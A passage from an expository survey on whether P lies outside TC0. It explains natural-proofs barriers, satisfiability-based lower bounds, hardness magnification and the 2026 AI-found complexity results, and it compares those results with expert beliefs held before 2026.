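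1. Choose n to be a small power of m, such as m^0.3, and set all but n of the function's input bits to 0.
2. Ask for the outputs on all 2ⁿ settings of the other bits, and write them down as a truth table.
3. Test whether the table has the natural property.
4. Guess "random" if it does and "pseudorandom" if it does not.

If the outputs are coin flips, the test accepts at least half the time, because the property is large. If they come from the keyed function, the test rejects, because once the key is fixed, that function has a threshold circuit of size polynomial in m, and therefore in n, and no function with a circuit that small has the property.

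The attack takes time 2^O(n), far less than trying all 2^m keys. For example, if the key has 4,096 bits, there are 2^4096 possible keys, but with n = 12 the truth table has only 4,096 entries. A test whose running time is the cube of the table's length then takes about 69 billion steps, which a computer can do easily. So if even one family in TC0 resists all attacks that run in time 2^(m^ε), for some fixed ε > 0, there is no natural property against TC0.

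Attacks of this kind exist for weaker classes. In 2016, Carmosino, Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Kolokolova showed how to turn the natural property in the polynomial argument into an algorithm that learns AC0[p] functions from their outputs in quasi-polynomial time. Grewal and Kumar's *Improved Circuit Lower Bounds and Quantum-Classical Separations* extends both the lower bound and the learning algorithm to circuits with more powerful gates. Each of these gates can compute any function on inputs that differ from a fixed string in at most k places, but must give the same output on all other inputs.

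These gates include some threshold gates, such as one that checks whether more than k inputs are 1, but k can't exceed about n^(1/(2d)) in a depth-d circuit on n bits. For a million bits and depth three, that limit is about 10, ignoring constant factors, while a majority gate on the same bits has a threshold of 500,000.

### Pseudorandom functions in TC0

Naor and Reingold proposed the standard candidates in 1997. One of them has a key consisting of a number g and a list of secret numbers a0, a1, ..., an. Its value on an input x is g raised to an exponent, modulo a large prime, where the exponent is the product of a0 and every ai for which the i-th bit of x is 1. TC0 circuits can compute this because they can multiply a list of numbers in constant depth. They can raise g to a power in the same way, by storing g, g², g⁴, g⁸ and so on, and multiplying the ones they need.

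This function is pseudorandom if the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption holds. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm given g^a and g^b can distinguish g^(ab) from a random power of g. Naor and Reingold also constructed a function in TC0 that is pseudorandom if factoring large numbers is hard.

Banerjee, Peikert and Rosen added a lattice-based candidate in 2012. In the version that TC0 circuits can compute, the secrets are polynomials instead of numbers. The circuit multiplies the polynomials that the input selects, then rounds the coefficients of the product. The function's security depends on the ring version of the learning-with-errors assumption. Suppose somebody multiplies many random polynomials by one secret polynomial and adds a small random error to each product. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the results from random polynomials.

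The barrier holds even if quantum computers can break the functions it relies on, because those functions need to resist only classical attacks, which run on ordinary computers. The test for a natural property runs on an ordinary computer, so a natural property would provide a classical attack. Shor's 1994 quantum algorithm already breaks both of Naor and Reingold's functions, but this does not remove the barrier. The same reasoning covers the quantum algorithm that Anthropic published on 30 November 2026. It solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026). Ring learning with errors is a structured-lattice problem, but even if the algorithm covers the version that Banerjee, Peikert and Rosen need, it does not give a classical attack.

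A fast classical algorithm for factoring and discrete logarithms would break both of Naor and Reingold's functions, and the barrier would then depend on the lattice function. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (25 November 2026), Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" that AI companies had unpublished results on breaking cryptosystems, but much less sure what they were. In December 2026, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that there were unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*). Without the details, one can't tell whether these discoveries include a classical attack on any of the TC0 candidates.

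The barrier is conditional, since nobody has proved that any pseudorandom function exists. Proving the barrier unconditionally for polynomial-size circuits of any depth would mean proving that there is no natural property against them, and *Natural Proofs Versus Derandomization* (Williams, 2012) shows that this would also prove P ≠ NP.

Williams also worked out which of the conditions a successful proof can violate. If the conjecture is true, being the truth table of the circuit value problem is a constructive and useful property. It is constructive because an algorithm can compute that table in time 2^O(n) and compare it with the one it receives. It is useful because, at infinitely many input lengths, every function with small threshold circuits fails this test. But it is not large, because only one function passes at each length, out of about four billion for n = 5.

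Williams proved that the same holds for much weaker lower bounds. NEXP lies outside TC0 if and only if some polynomial-time algorithm is useful against TC0 in this sense. So a proof can't avoid the barrier by using a slow test, and has to use a property of its hard problem that most functions lack.

### Lower bounds from satisfiability algorithms

Diagonalization is the oldest way to prove that a problem is hard. One lists all the fast algorithms and constructs a problem that each of them gets wrong on at least one input. This method proves that NEXP is larger than NP. It doesn't work directly against non-uniform circuits, because a family of such circuits may have no finite description to list.

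*A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (Williams, 2011) gives a more formal reason. The usual diagonalization argument still works if programs and circuits may consult an oracle, a device that instantly answers questions of some fixed kind. But with some oracles, polynomial-size circuits can solve every problem in NEXP, so the argument can't prove that any NEXP problem needs larger circuits.

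Williams's method starts by assuming that small circuits solve every problem in NEXP. It then uses those circuits to build an impossibly fast algorithm for any problem whose solutions a program can check in 2ⁿ steps on an input of n bits.

The question about this input can be rewritten as an instance of 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a formula true. The formula is an AND of clauses, and each clause is an OR of three variables or their negations. The formula for this input has about n⁴ · 2ⁿ clauses, too many to write down, but a small circuit D describes it. Given a clause number i, which is about n + 4 log n bits long, D outputs the i-th clause.

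If small circuits solve every problem in NEXP, then every satisfiable formula of this kind has a satisfying assignment that a small circuit W can describe. Given the number of a variable, W outputs that variable's value. W is small enough to be guessed in full by a nondeterministic program, which is one that may guess a solution and then check it.

To check the guess, the program combines D with three copies of W. The combined circuit takes a clause number i, finds the clause and the values of its three variables, and outputs 1 if the clause is false. W describes a satisfying assignment exactly when the combined circuit never outputs 1. So the program can check whether one small circuit is satisfiable instead of checking exponentially many clauses.

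Trying every clause number saves no time, because there are about n⁴ · 2ⁿ of them. For n = 1,000, the extra 4 log n bits multiply the work by about a trillion. But if a satisfiability algorithm is faster than exhaustive search by a factor that grows faster than any fixed power of n, the total work falls below 2ⁿ. Nondeterministic programs could then solve every problem of this kind in noticeably fewer than 2ⁿ steps. This contradicts the nondeterministic time hierarchy theorem, which says that some of these problems need the full 2ⁿ steps. So if such an algorithm exists, small circuits cannot solve every problem in NEXP.

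*Improving Exhaustive Search Implies Superpolynomial Lower Bounds* (Williams, 2010) proves that if an algorithm can decide satisfiability for polynomial-size circuits of any depth slightly faster than exhaustive search, then some problem in NEXP has no polynomial-size circuits. A running time of 2ⁿ/n^(log n) on circuits with n inputs would be enough, but no one knows how to achieve even that for general circuits.

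For a restricted class such as TC0, W belongs to the class, and the satisfiability algorithm must handle the circuit that combines D and W. A complicated D would make that circuit deeper. *Local reductions* (Jahanjou, Miles and Viola, 2013) gives a version of D in which each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits. As a result, if an algorithm decides satisfiability for polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth d + 2 in time 2ⁿ/n^ω(1), then some problem in NE has no polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth d. Here n^ω(1), the saving over 2ⁿ, grows faster than any fixed power of n, and NE is the part of NEXP whose solutions a program can check in time 2^O(n). Such algorithms for every constant depth would prove that NEXP is not contained in TC0.

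As of August 2026, nobody had such an algorithm for polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth three, according to the open-problem catalogue entry *Extend the nontrivial-SAT frontier past ACC0∘THR*. The known algorithms for greater depths work only on circuits with at most n^(1+c^(−d)) wires, barely more than linear, or on circuits that restrict where threshold gates may appear.

An approximate answer would also be enough. An algorithm would only have to distinguish TC0 circuits that output 1 on at least two thirds of their inputs from those that output 1 on at most a third, slightly faster than exhaustive search and without using random numbers. With random numbers this is easy, because one can try a few hundred random inputs and count how many give 1.

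*Quantified derandomization of linear threshold circuits* (Tell, 2017) gives an almost polynomial-time algorithm for an easier version of the derandomization problem. In this version, a circuit of depth d gives the same output on all but at most 2^(n^(1−1/(5d))) of its 2ⁿ inputs, and the algorithm has to determine that output. Tell's algorithm works for circuits with up to n^(1+2^(−10d)) wires. An algorithm that worked for circuits with up to n^(1+O(1/d)) wires would imply that NEXP is not contained in TC0, even if it were much slower than Tell's.

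Amplifying a majority connects the two versions. A new circuit uses its input to generate many sample inputs for the original circuit, runs the original on all of them and takes the majority of the outputs. If the original outputs 1 on two thirds of its inputs, the new circuit outputs 1 on almost all of its own inputs. Tell found a way to generate the samples with few wires. At depth three, the exponent in the number of wires would still have to rise from about one billionth above 1 to roughly 1.3, ignoring the constant factor in O(1/d).

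Even if this method succeeded completely, the conjecture would remain open. The method requires guessing W, so it can be used to show that hard problems exist in classes that allow guessing, such as NEXP and NQP, but not in P.

### What the new 3-SAT algorithms give

In October 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic found algorithms that solve 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^o(n), so the exponent grows more slowly than n. The exponent in OpenAI's algorithm is proportional to n log log n/√(log n), as Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). This algorithm saves far more time than Williams's method requires, but it takes formulas as input, not circuits.

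Translating a circuit into a 3-SAT formula adds a variable for each gate. If gate g computes x AND y, the formula gets the clauses

(NOT g OR x), (NOT g OR y), (g OR NOT x OR NOT y)

These hold exactly when g has the correct value. A circuit with n inputs and s two-input gates therefore becomes a formula with n + s variables. The new algorithms take time 2^(o(n+s)) on this formula, while trying every input to the circuit takes only about 2ⁿ evaluations.

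For circuits of linear size, the new algorithms are faster than trying every input. Suppose the formula has N variables, where N is about 2^65,536. Then √(log N)/log log N is 256/16, so OpenAI's algorithm divides the exponent by about 16, ignoring constant factors. If the circuit has n inputs and 10n gates, the formula has 11n variables and the exponent is about 11n/16, which is less than the exponent of n for trying every input. With n² gates, the exponent is about n²/16, and trying every input is much faster. Making n larger doesn't help, because n² grows much faster than the divisor.

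Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. An input of that size is far beyond any real computer. But lower bounds concern what happens as n grows without limit, so even such an algorithm can be used to prove one.

Jahanjou, Miles and Viola state that if, for every ε > 0, an algorithm that uses no random numbers solves 3-SAT in time 2^(εn), then some problem in E^NP has no linear-size circuits. Williams had already proved this in 2010. Neither OpenAI's algorithm, as Szeider notes, nor the one in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) uses random numbers, so the condition holds. The time saved is enough to extend the result to slightly larger circuits, which explains the bound of about n√(log n) gates for E^NP in the previous section.

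For threshold circuits of constant depth, this adds little, because the wire bound that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved for parity is already larger.

Proving a lower bound against polynomial-size circuits this way would require a 3-SAT algorithm that runs in time 2^(n^o(1)), where the exponent grows more slowly than every fixed power of n. Even for a circuit with n^100 gates, the exponent would then be far below n. Williams's theorem would then imply that NEXP is outside the class of problems with polynomial-size circuits, and so outside TC0. Fortnow notes that subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require the same running time, and that OpenAI's result does not come close to it.

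The October algorithms also closed off one indirect route to a threshold lower bound. Williams (2024), in *The Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture and Non-Uniform Circuit Lower Bounds*, had proved that at least one of the following is true:

- Linear-size circuits of a restricted form, called series-parallel, cannot solve every problem in E^NP.
- Two-layer circuits of exact threshold gates need exponentially many gates to decide whether two strings both have a 1 in the same position. An exact threshold gate outputs 1 when its weighted sum equals a fixed value.

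The series-parallel statement is true, because no linear-size circuits of any form can solve every problem in E^NP. Williams's theorem implies the bound for exact threshold gates only if that statement is false, so we can no longer learn anything about those gates from the theorem.

### How a small bound could be enough

For some problems, a barely superlinear lower bound on circuit size would rule out circuits of every polynomial size, an effect called hardness magnification. One example is deciding whether the product of a list of n permutations of five objects is the identity, the permutation that leaves every object in place. This is called the S5 word problem, and it is complete for NC1.

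If constant-depth threshold circuits could multiply n permutations with n³ wires, they could also do it with about n^1.2 wires, at ten times the depth. The new circuit would split the list into n^0.9 blocks of n^0.1 permutations each. Multiplying the permutations in one block takes n^0.3 wires, so all the blocks together take n^1.2. This leaves n^0.9 products, which the circuit would split into blocks of the same size and multiply again. After ten rounds, only one permutation would remain. Using blocks of n^0.01 permutations would reduce the number of wires to about n^1.02, at a hundred times the original depth.

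The same calculation works for any polynomial in place of n³. If the problem has polynomial-size threshold circuits of constant depth, it also has threshold circuits with almost linearly many wires at some larger constant depth. So a lower bound of n^1.01 wires at every constant depth would show that the problem is not in TC0. Allender and Koucký proved in 2010 that such a bound for formula evaluation, with any fixed exponent above 1, would imply TC0 ≠ NC1.

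Chen and Tell's 2019 theorem allows the exponent to approach 1 as the depth grows. The blocks can differ in size. Later rounds start with fewer permutations, so they can use larger blocks without using more wires than the first round. In the example with n³ wires, ten rounds then need only about n^1.02 wires instead of n^1.2. In general, this construction uses about n^(1+c^(−d)) wires at depth d, where c is above 1 and depends on the starting circuit. Excluding every possible starting circuit therefore requires a lower bound of this form for every c above 1.

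In the known bound for parity, by comparison, c is about 2.41. If the circuit with n³ wires had depth five, c would be about 1.08. Ten rounds would give depth 50 and about n^1.02 wires. At that depth, the parity bound excludes only circuits with fewer than about n^(1+10^(−19)) wires, so the same bound for permutations would not exclude this circuit.

The catalogue entry *TC0 wires* suggests proving the stronger bound for formula evaluation or another NC1-complete problem, because nobody has proved a wire bound that uses the structure of such problems. The entry also lists a 2019 theorem by Oliveira, Pich and Santhanam about Gap-MKtP, which concerns how far one can compress a string if decompression must be fast. The theorem states that if one can prove a lower bound of N^(1+ε) on the size of TC0 circuits for Gap-MKtP, where N is the input length, then TC0 does not contain EXP, the class of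 problems solvable in exponential time.

Magnification is the only approach here that would settle the conjecture itself, because it would prove TC0 ≠ NC1, which implies the conjecture. But natural proofs may be unable to establish even the low bound that magnification needs. In 2012 Miles and Viola proposed a pseudorandom function that TC0 circuits of size n^(1+ε) can compute, for any ε above 0. If it is secure, no natural proof can establish a bound of n^(1+ε) at every constant depth. The evidence for its security is weaker than for Naor and Reingold's functions, because its security doesn't follow from a standard assumption such as the hardness of factoring.

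### The proof that VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs of a superpolynomial lower bound for algebraic circuits, which add and multiply numbers. The bound applies to the permanent of an n × n matrix. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of n entries, and the permanent is the sum of all these products. The determinant is the same sum with minus signs in front of half the products. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc.

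Algebraic circuits of polynomial size can compute the determinant. Anthropic proved that the permanent needs circuits of size 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)), and OpenAI proved a similar bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3. These bounds eventually exceed every polynomial, but they grow slowly. If the constant in the exponent is taken to be 1, Anthropic's bound is n³ at n = 2^27 and reaches n^10 only at n = 2^1000. The best known circuits for the permanent have size about 2ⁿ.

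According to the outline in Computational Complexity, Anthropic's proof uses a variant of Strassen's asymptotic spectrum, a theory that compares algebraic problems by how efficiently many copies of one can be converted into another. The proof splits into two cases and settles one with a rank argument and the other by diagonalization. A rank argument assigns a matrix to each polynomial so that a small circuit forces the matrix to have low rank. A polynomial whose matrix has high rank therefore has no small circuit.

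Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, expects that the diagonalization step lets both proofs avoid the natural-proofs barrier. Diagonalization constructs one particular hard function, so it need not provide a property that most functions have. If Aaronson is right, the proofs show that researchers can get past this kind of barrier for a circuit class they had struggled with since the 1970s.

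Fortnow suggests that the technique may not carry over to Boolean circuits because it is hard to tell whether a Boolean circuit ever outputs 1. This problem is NP-complete even for circuits of depth two. The corresponding problem for algebraic circuits is to decide whether a circuit computes a nonzero polynomial, which can be done by evaluating it at random numbers. If each number is drawn from a million possible values, a nonzero polynomial of degree 100 equals zero with probability at most one in 10,000.

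The Boolean counterpart of VP ≠ VNP would be a theorem that polynomial-size circuits of depth (log n)² cannot solve every problem in #P, the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem. TC0 circuits are weaker, so they could not solve every #P problem either. But #P is at least as hard as NP, so the theorem would not provide a problem in P that TC0 circuits cannot solve.

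Fortnow and Aaronson drew different conclusions about P versus NP. Fortnow wrote on 24 November that the question remained "far out of reach for man or machine". Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP, which had fallen from 97 per cent when the Exponential Time Hypothesis failed, rose from 95 to 96 per cent the same day. A day later, after OpenAI had also proved its lower bound for matrix multiplication, he felt for the first time that a proof was "not far".

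## What is the evidence that it is true, and how strong is it?

The evidence for the conjecture is indirect. Nobody has found a highly parallel algorithm for any P-complete problem, and a TC0 algorithm for one would make several complexity classes equal that most researchers consider different. The evidence against it is that some problems that seemed to need many serial steps, or a lot of memory, turned out not to. In *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, Barak (2012) argues that "there can be such a thing as too much skepticism in science", so researchers should weigh evidence of this kind instead of staying agnostic until there is a proof.

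### Fifty years without a parallel algorithm

Ladner proved in 1975 that the circuit value problem is P-complete. Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo's 1995 book *Limits to Parallel Computation* lists more than a hundred other P-complete problems, including linear programming and a version of the problem of finding the maximum flow through a network. Many of these problems matter in practice, so people had good reasons to look for parallel algorithms.

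They were also attempting something much easier than finding TC0 circuits. They usually aimed for NC, the class of problems with polynomial-size circuits whose depth is at most a fixed power of log n, where n is the number of input bits. For a million input bits, a depth of (log n)³ would allow about 8,000 layers. Nobody has found NC circuits for any P-complete problem, and the conjecture is false only if a fixed number of layers is enough for inputs of every length.

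Failed attempts to refute a conjecture are, on their own, weak evidence for it. In a document from about 2024, published in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026), Gasarch counted such failures as one reason to believe that P ≠ NP but found another more compelling: a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all of NP. Gasarch regretted that three other popular assumptions lacked this second kind of support. These were the Exponential Time Hypothesis and assumptions about two problems, 3SUM, which asks whether three numbers on a list add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths, which asks for the shortest distance between every two points in a network. All three assumptions were refuted in October 2026.

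The conjecture about TC0 has the second kind of support. Gasarch counted 15 to 20 problems equivalent to 3SUM, whereas a TC0 algorithm for circuit value would give a TC0 algorithm for every problem in P.

Researchers have also proved versions of the conjecture for circuits without NOT gates. Yao showed in 1989 that constant-depth circuits of majority gates, with no NOT gates, need exponential size to evaluate certain formulas made of ANDs and ORs. Raz and McKenzie showed in 1997 that without NOT gates, some functions have polynomial-size circuits but none whose depth is a power of log n. These theorems are only mild evidence, because NOT gates can greatly reduce the size a circuit needs. For example, deciding whether all the points of a network can be paired off along its links is in P, so polynomial-size circuits with NOT gates can do it, but Razborov proved in 1985 that circuits without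 NOT gates need superpolynomial size.

### What would follow if it were false

Suppose that threshold circuits of depth 12 and polynomial size could solve the circuit value problem. Then we could convert any family of polynomial-size circuits, however deep, into an equivalent family of depth 12 by wiring each circuit's description into the depth-12 circuit as constants. Depth 12 would therefore be enough for every problem that polynomial-size circuits can solve, and adding more layers could at most reduce the number of gates.

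If the uniform version of the conjecture is false, every problem solvable in polynomial time can also be solved using memory proportional to log n, where n is the input length. It would also follow, by padding inputs to exponential length, that EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, equals the counting hierarchy (CH).

The first level of the counting hierarchy (CH) is PP. A problem in PP is to decide whether more than half of all strings of some polynomial length pass a test that runs in polynomial time. An example is deciding whether more than half of the ways to assign true or false to a formula's variables make the formula true. At the second level, the test may also use instant answers to PP problems. At the third level, it may use instant answers to second-level problems, and so on. CH contains the problems at all these levels.

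The derivation of EXP = CH uses the stricter kind of uniformity, in which a fast algorithm can find a gate's type and connections from its number:

1. Take a problem in EXP that a program solves in, say, 2^(n²) steps. Add 2^(n²) blank symbols to every input. The padded problem is in P, since the running time is now small compared with the length of the input.
2. If P equals uniform TC0, the padded problem has majority circuits of some constant depth d. Their size is a polynomial in 2^(n²), far too large to write down, but a gate's number has only about n² bits, up to a constant factor. A program can therefore look up any single gate in time polynomial in n.
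3. A gate in the first layer outputs 1 if at least half of its exponentially many input wires carry a 1. This is a PP question, because a program can quickly check any one wire.
4. A gate in the second layer asks the same about the outputs of first-layer gates, so it needs a test with instant answers to PP questions. Continuing in this way, the output gate poses a question at level d of the counting hierarchy.

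So CH contains EXP. EXP also contains CH, because an exponential-time program can try all the strings at each of a fixed number of levels.

Chess on an n × n board is complete for EXP, and a game can last exponentially many moves. If EXP equals CH, one could find out who wins by asking the same number of nested majority questions for every board size. PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, lies between CH and EXP, so it would equal both. Most researchers find this very hard to believe, but nobody can rule it out.

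The same padding argument proves an actual lower bound. As Computational Complexity recounts, Valiant showed that computing the permanent of a matrix, even one containing only zeros and ones, is as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem. Allender proved in the 1990s that uniform TC0 circuits cannot compute the permanent.

Uniform TC0 does not contain PP. Suppose it did. Then P would also contain PP, because P contains uniform TC0. An oracle for PP would add no power to a polynomial-time computation, so the counting hierarchy (CH) would collapse, level by level, to P. Since PP contains P, uniform TC0 would also contain P, and padding would give EXP = CH. EXP would therefore equal P, which contradicts the time hierarchy theorem.

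Allender's theorem shows that if uniform TC0 equals P, no polynomial-time program can compute the permanent. This does not settle the uniform conjecture, because the permanent may well lie outside P.

The padding argument fails at the second step for the non-uniform conjecture. Exponential-size circuits can solve any problem by listing the answers, so the existence of such a circuit shows nothing about a problem unless an algorithm describes the gates. The case for the non-uniform conjecture therefore has to rest on the lack of known parallel algorithms and on how implausible it seems that a fixed depth could replace all others.

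### Serial-looking problems that turned out otherwise

Long division looks serial, because each digit of the quotient depends on the remainder that the previous digit leaves. In 1986 Beame, Cook and Hoover found circuits of logarithmic depth for division, and other researchers soon found constant-depth threshold circuits. To divide x by y, one can scale y to lie between 1/2 and 1 and use the series

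1/y = 1 + (1 − y) + (1 − y)² + (1 − y)³ + ...

For y = 0.75, the first four terms add up to 1.328, and the exact value is about 1.333. About n terms give n bits of accuracy, and a circuit can compute all of them at once if it can multiply a list of numbers in constant depth.

The circuit multiplies the numbers modulo many small primes, where it can add exponents instead of multiplying. Modulo 7, for example, 3, 5, 6 and 4 are equal to 3¹, 3⁵, 3³ and 3⁴. The exponents add up to 13, and 3⁶ is 1 modulo 7, so the product is 3¹³ = 3¹ = 3. The circuit looks up the exponents in a small table and adds them, which threshold gates do well. It then reconstructs the full product from the remainders.

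Beame, Cook and Hoover's circuits contained numbers that seemed to take polynomial time to compute, so the circuits were not uniform in the strict sense. Hesse, Allender and Barrington removed this obstacle in the early 2000s and showed that division is in uniform TC0.

Long division works one digit at a time, yet division is in TC0, so a problem is not necessarily serial just because its familiar algorithm is. But the parallel method for division relies on facts about powers and remainders. In the circuit value problem, the gates can be connected in any pattern, and nobody knows of a comparable structure to exploit.

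Barrington's theorem, from 1986, undermined a different intuition, that a computation with almost no memory must be weak. The theorem concerns programs that read input bits in a prearranged order, may read the same bit many times, and have no memory beyond which of five states they are in. Researchers had conjectured that programs with such a small fixed memory need more than polynomial length to compute majority, which seems to require keeping a count. Barrington proved that five-state programs of polynomial length can solve every problem in NC1, including majority.

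In Barrington's construction, every instruction rearranges the five states. A program for a condition f moves the states around a single cycle σ if f is true and leaves them all in place if f is false. The program for f AND g runs the program for f with cycle σ, then the program for g with another cycle τ, then f's program with σ reversed, then g's program with τ reversed. If f is false, its two parts have no net effect and the two parts for g cancel, so every state ends where it started. The same happens if g is false.

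If both are true, all four parts take effect. Let σ be 1→2→3→4→5→1 and τ be 1→3→5→4→2→1. State 1 then moves to 2, to 1, to 5 and to 3. Tracing all five states this way gives the cycle 1→3→2→5→4→1, which again moves every state and can stand for "true" in the next AND. Each level of the circuit makes the program at most four times as long, so a circuit of logarithmic depth gives a program of polynomial length.

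Computing the combined effect of such a program is the S5 word problem, which is why that problem is complete for NC1. The theorem shows how much can be computed with a fixed amount of memory, and it may be a good reason to be less sure that TC0 ≠ NC1. But it does not show that the word problem is in TC0, and even a proof that TC0 = NC1 would not refute the conjecture.

Tree evaluation is a more recent case. Stephen Cook and several colleagues introduced the problem around 2010 in the hope of proving L ≠ P. The input is a binary tree with a number from 1 to k at each leaf. Every other node has a table that gives its value for each pair of values of its two children, and the task is to find the value of the top node. The obvious program evaluates the tree branch by branch and stores one finished value per level, which can take about (log n)² bits of memory. If no program can solve the problem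 with O(log n) bits, L and P differ.

In 2024 James Cook and Mertz published an algorithm that needs only about log n · log log n bits of memory. Ignoring constant factors, this reduces the memory from 1,048,576 bits to 10,240 when log n is 1,024. An algorithm that placed the problem in L would have to use only about 1,024 bits.

Their algorithm uses memory that is already full. Suppose two registers hold numbers a and b that the program will need again later, and it wants the product of two other numbers, x and y. It can temporarily add x and y to the registers and combine four products:

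(a + x)(b + y) − (a + x)b − a(b + y) + ab = xy

With a = 7, b = 2, x = 3 and y = 5, this is 70 − 20 − 49 + 14 = 15. The old contents cancel, so the program can restore them afterwards and never needs empty registers.

Many people had assumed that each unfinished calculation needs its own memory, which was the reason to expect tree evaluation to separate L from P. If tree evaluation turned out to be in L, one route to proving the two classes different would be lost, but they would not be shown equal. We would also learn little about the hardest problems in P, because tree evaluation has circuits of depth about (log n)² and nobody has shown that it is P-complete.

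In 2025 Williams used Cook and Mertz's algorithm to simulate any computation of t steps in memory proportional to √(t log t). The result applies to multitape Turing machines, a standard mathematical model of a computer. The previous best bound, from 1975, was t/log t. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, the new bound is about 6 million memory cells instead of 25 billion. Williams's method divides the computation into blocks and represents how later blocks depend on earlier ones as a tree, which the algorithm then evaluates.

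Hardly anyone had expected such a large saving for arbitrary computations. A program that takes n⁴ steps can now be run in roughly n² memory, which is still far more than the log n that the failure of the uniform conjecture would require. The simulation can also take exponentially longer than the original program. Because more memory provably solves more problems, the theorem also implies that some problems solvable with memory s need nearly s² steps. This is a small advance towards proving that P and PSPACE differ.

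### What researchers believe

The best-known probability estimates are for related statements. In the 2018 essay *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity*, Williams gave TC0 ≠ NC1 a probability of 50 per cent, P ≠ NP 80 per cent and the Exponential Time Hypothesis 70 per cent. Because TC0 ≠ NC1 implies the conjecture, anyone who accepts the estimate for TC0 ≠ NC1 should give the conjecture a probability of at least 50 per cent. How much higher depends on the probability that TC0 equals NC1 but P is larger, which the essay does not estimate.

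Williams warned, in a passage quoted on Stack Exchange, that his numbers were not rigorous and that their relative order mattered more. Some colleagues would give quite different numbers. In a reply on Computational Complexity (2018), Fortnow called the 20 per cent for P = NP "nearly 20% too high".

In Gasarch's polls, 61 per cent of respondents expected P ≠ NP in 2002, 83 per cent in 2012 and 88 per cent in 2019. Among those Gasarch counted as experts in 2019, the figure was 99 per cent. These figures cannot be applied to the conjecture that P is not contained in TC0, since neither that conjecture nor P ≠ NP is known to imply the other.

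Lipton (2017), one of the few prominent theorists who took P = NP seriously, described second thoughts in *P=NP* after noticing that P = NP would itself imply strong lower bounds. If P = NP, some problem solvable in quasi-polynomial time has no polynomial-size circuits. Suppose instead that P = NP and all such problems have polynomial-size circuits. By a theorem of Meyer, they would then belong to a class slightly above NP, which equals P if P = NP. Quasi-polynomial time would be no more powerful than polynomial time, which contradicts the time hierarchy theorem.

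Allender's theorem similarly implies that the permanent would be hard to compute if uniform TC0 equalled P. Lipton found it jarring that such lower bounds should "drop from the sky". But his reaction reflects how hard lower bounds are to prove, and two complexity classes can be equal while others differ.

### How expert beliefs fared in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled many old questions at once, which provided an unusual test of complexity theorists' intuitions. Fortnow and Gasarch give the new running times for 3SUM and shortest paths, and their *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) gives those for multiplying integers. A November post by Aaronson gives the final answers on matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform.

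Four more entries in the table come from Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The Unique Games Conjecture holds that it is NP-hard to find an assignment that satisfies even 1 per cent of the equations in certain systems where 99 per cent can be satisfied. L = BPL means that random numbers do not help programs whose memory is proportional to log n. QAC0 is a quantum counterpart of AC0. The unitary synthesis problem is whether a quantum computer can efficiently carry out any operation on its n quantum bits, given a suitable classical oracle.

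The last entry, the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, implies that quantum computers have no superpolynomial advantage on most inputs for a broad type of yes-or-no problem, counting only the number of input bits read. Aaronson (2026) reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that it was proved in November.

| Belief before 2026 | What AI systems found | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
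| 3-SAT takes exponential time, 2^(cn) for some c > 0 | An algorithm that takes 2^o(n) | No |
| 3SUM takes about n² steps | An algorithm that takes n^1.9992 | No |
| All-pairs shortest paths takes about n³ steps | An algorithm that takes n^2.9995 | No |
| Multiplying n-bit integers takes about n log n steps | An algorithm that takes n(log n)^(1−κ), for a tiny κ | No |
| The Fourier transform takes about n log n steps | The right answer is about n√(log n) | No |
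| The matrix multiplication exponent is 2 | It is 9/4, for circuits that operate on numbers | No |
| Unitary synthesis is impossible in general | It is always possible | No |
| The Unique Games Conjecture (opinion was divided) | A proof | Yes |
| VP ≠ VNP | A proof | Yes |
| L = BPL | A proof | Yes |
| QAC0 circuits cannot compute parity | A proof | Yes |
| The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | A proof | Yes |

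Seven of these twelve beliefs were wrong, and six of the seven were beliefs that something was harder than it is. The exception is matrix multiplication, where many experts had been too optimistic. The conjecture about TC0 is also a belief that something is hard, so this record seems to count against it.

The count is misleading, though, because false hardness assumptions tend to be refuted early, while many true ones stay open. A single algorithm can refute an assumption, but a proof has to rule out every possible algorithm. Fortnow made this point on the blog Computational Complexity in 2018 to explain why the field had produced fewer lower bounds than algorithms.

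Most of the failures also concern exact running times, and some of the improvements are tiny. On a list of a billion numbers, the new exponent for 3SUM saves about 1.6 per cent of the steps, ignoring constant factors. For integer multiplication, κ was first 2^−82 and later rose to about 2^−14.4, which still saves only about 0.02 per cent on numbers with 2^64 bits. These results were enough to refute the old assumptions, which ruled out any improvement of that form, however small.

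Experts already knew that such assumptions were risky. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow and Gasarch called the strong version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture "quite strong", and cautioned that one could not be completely confident in either. One turned out false and the other true. In 2018, Williams had given the strong hypothesis only a 25 per cent chance of being true.

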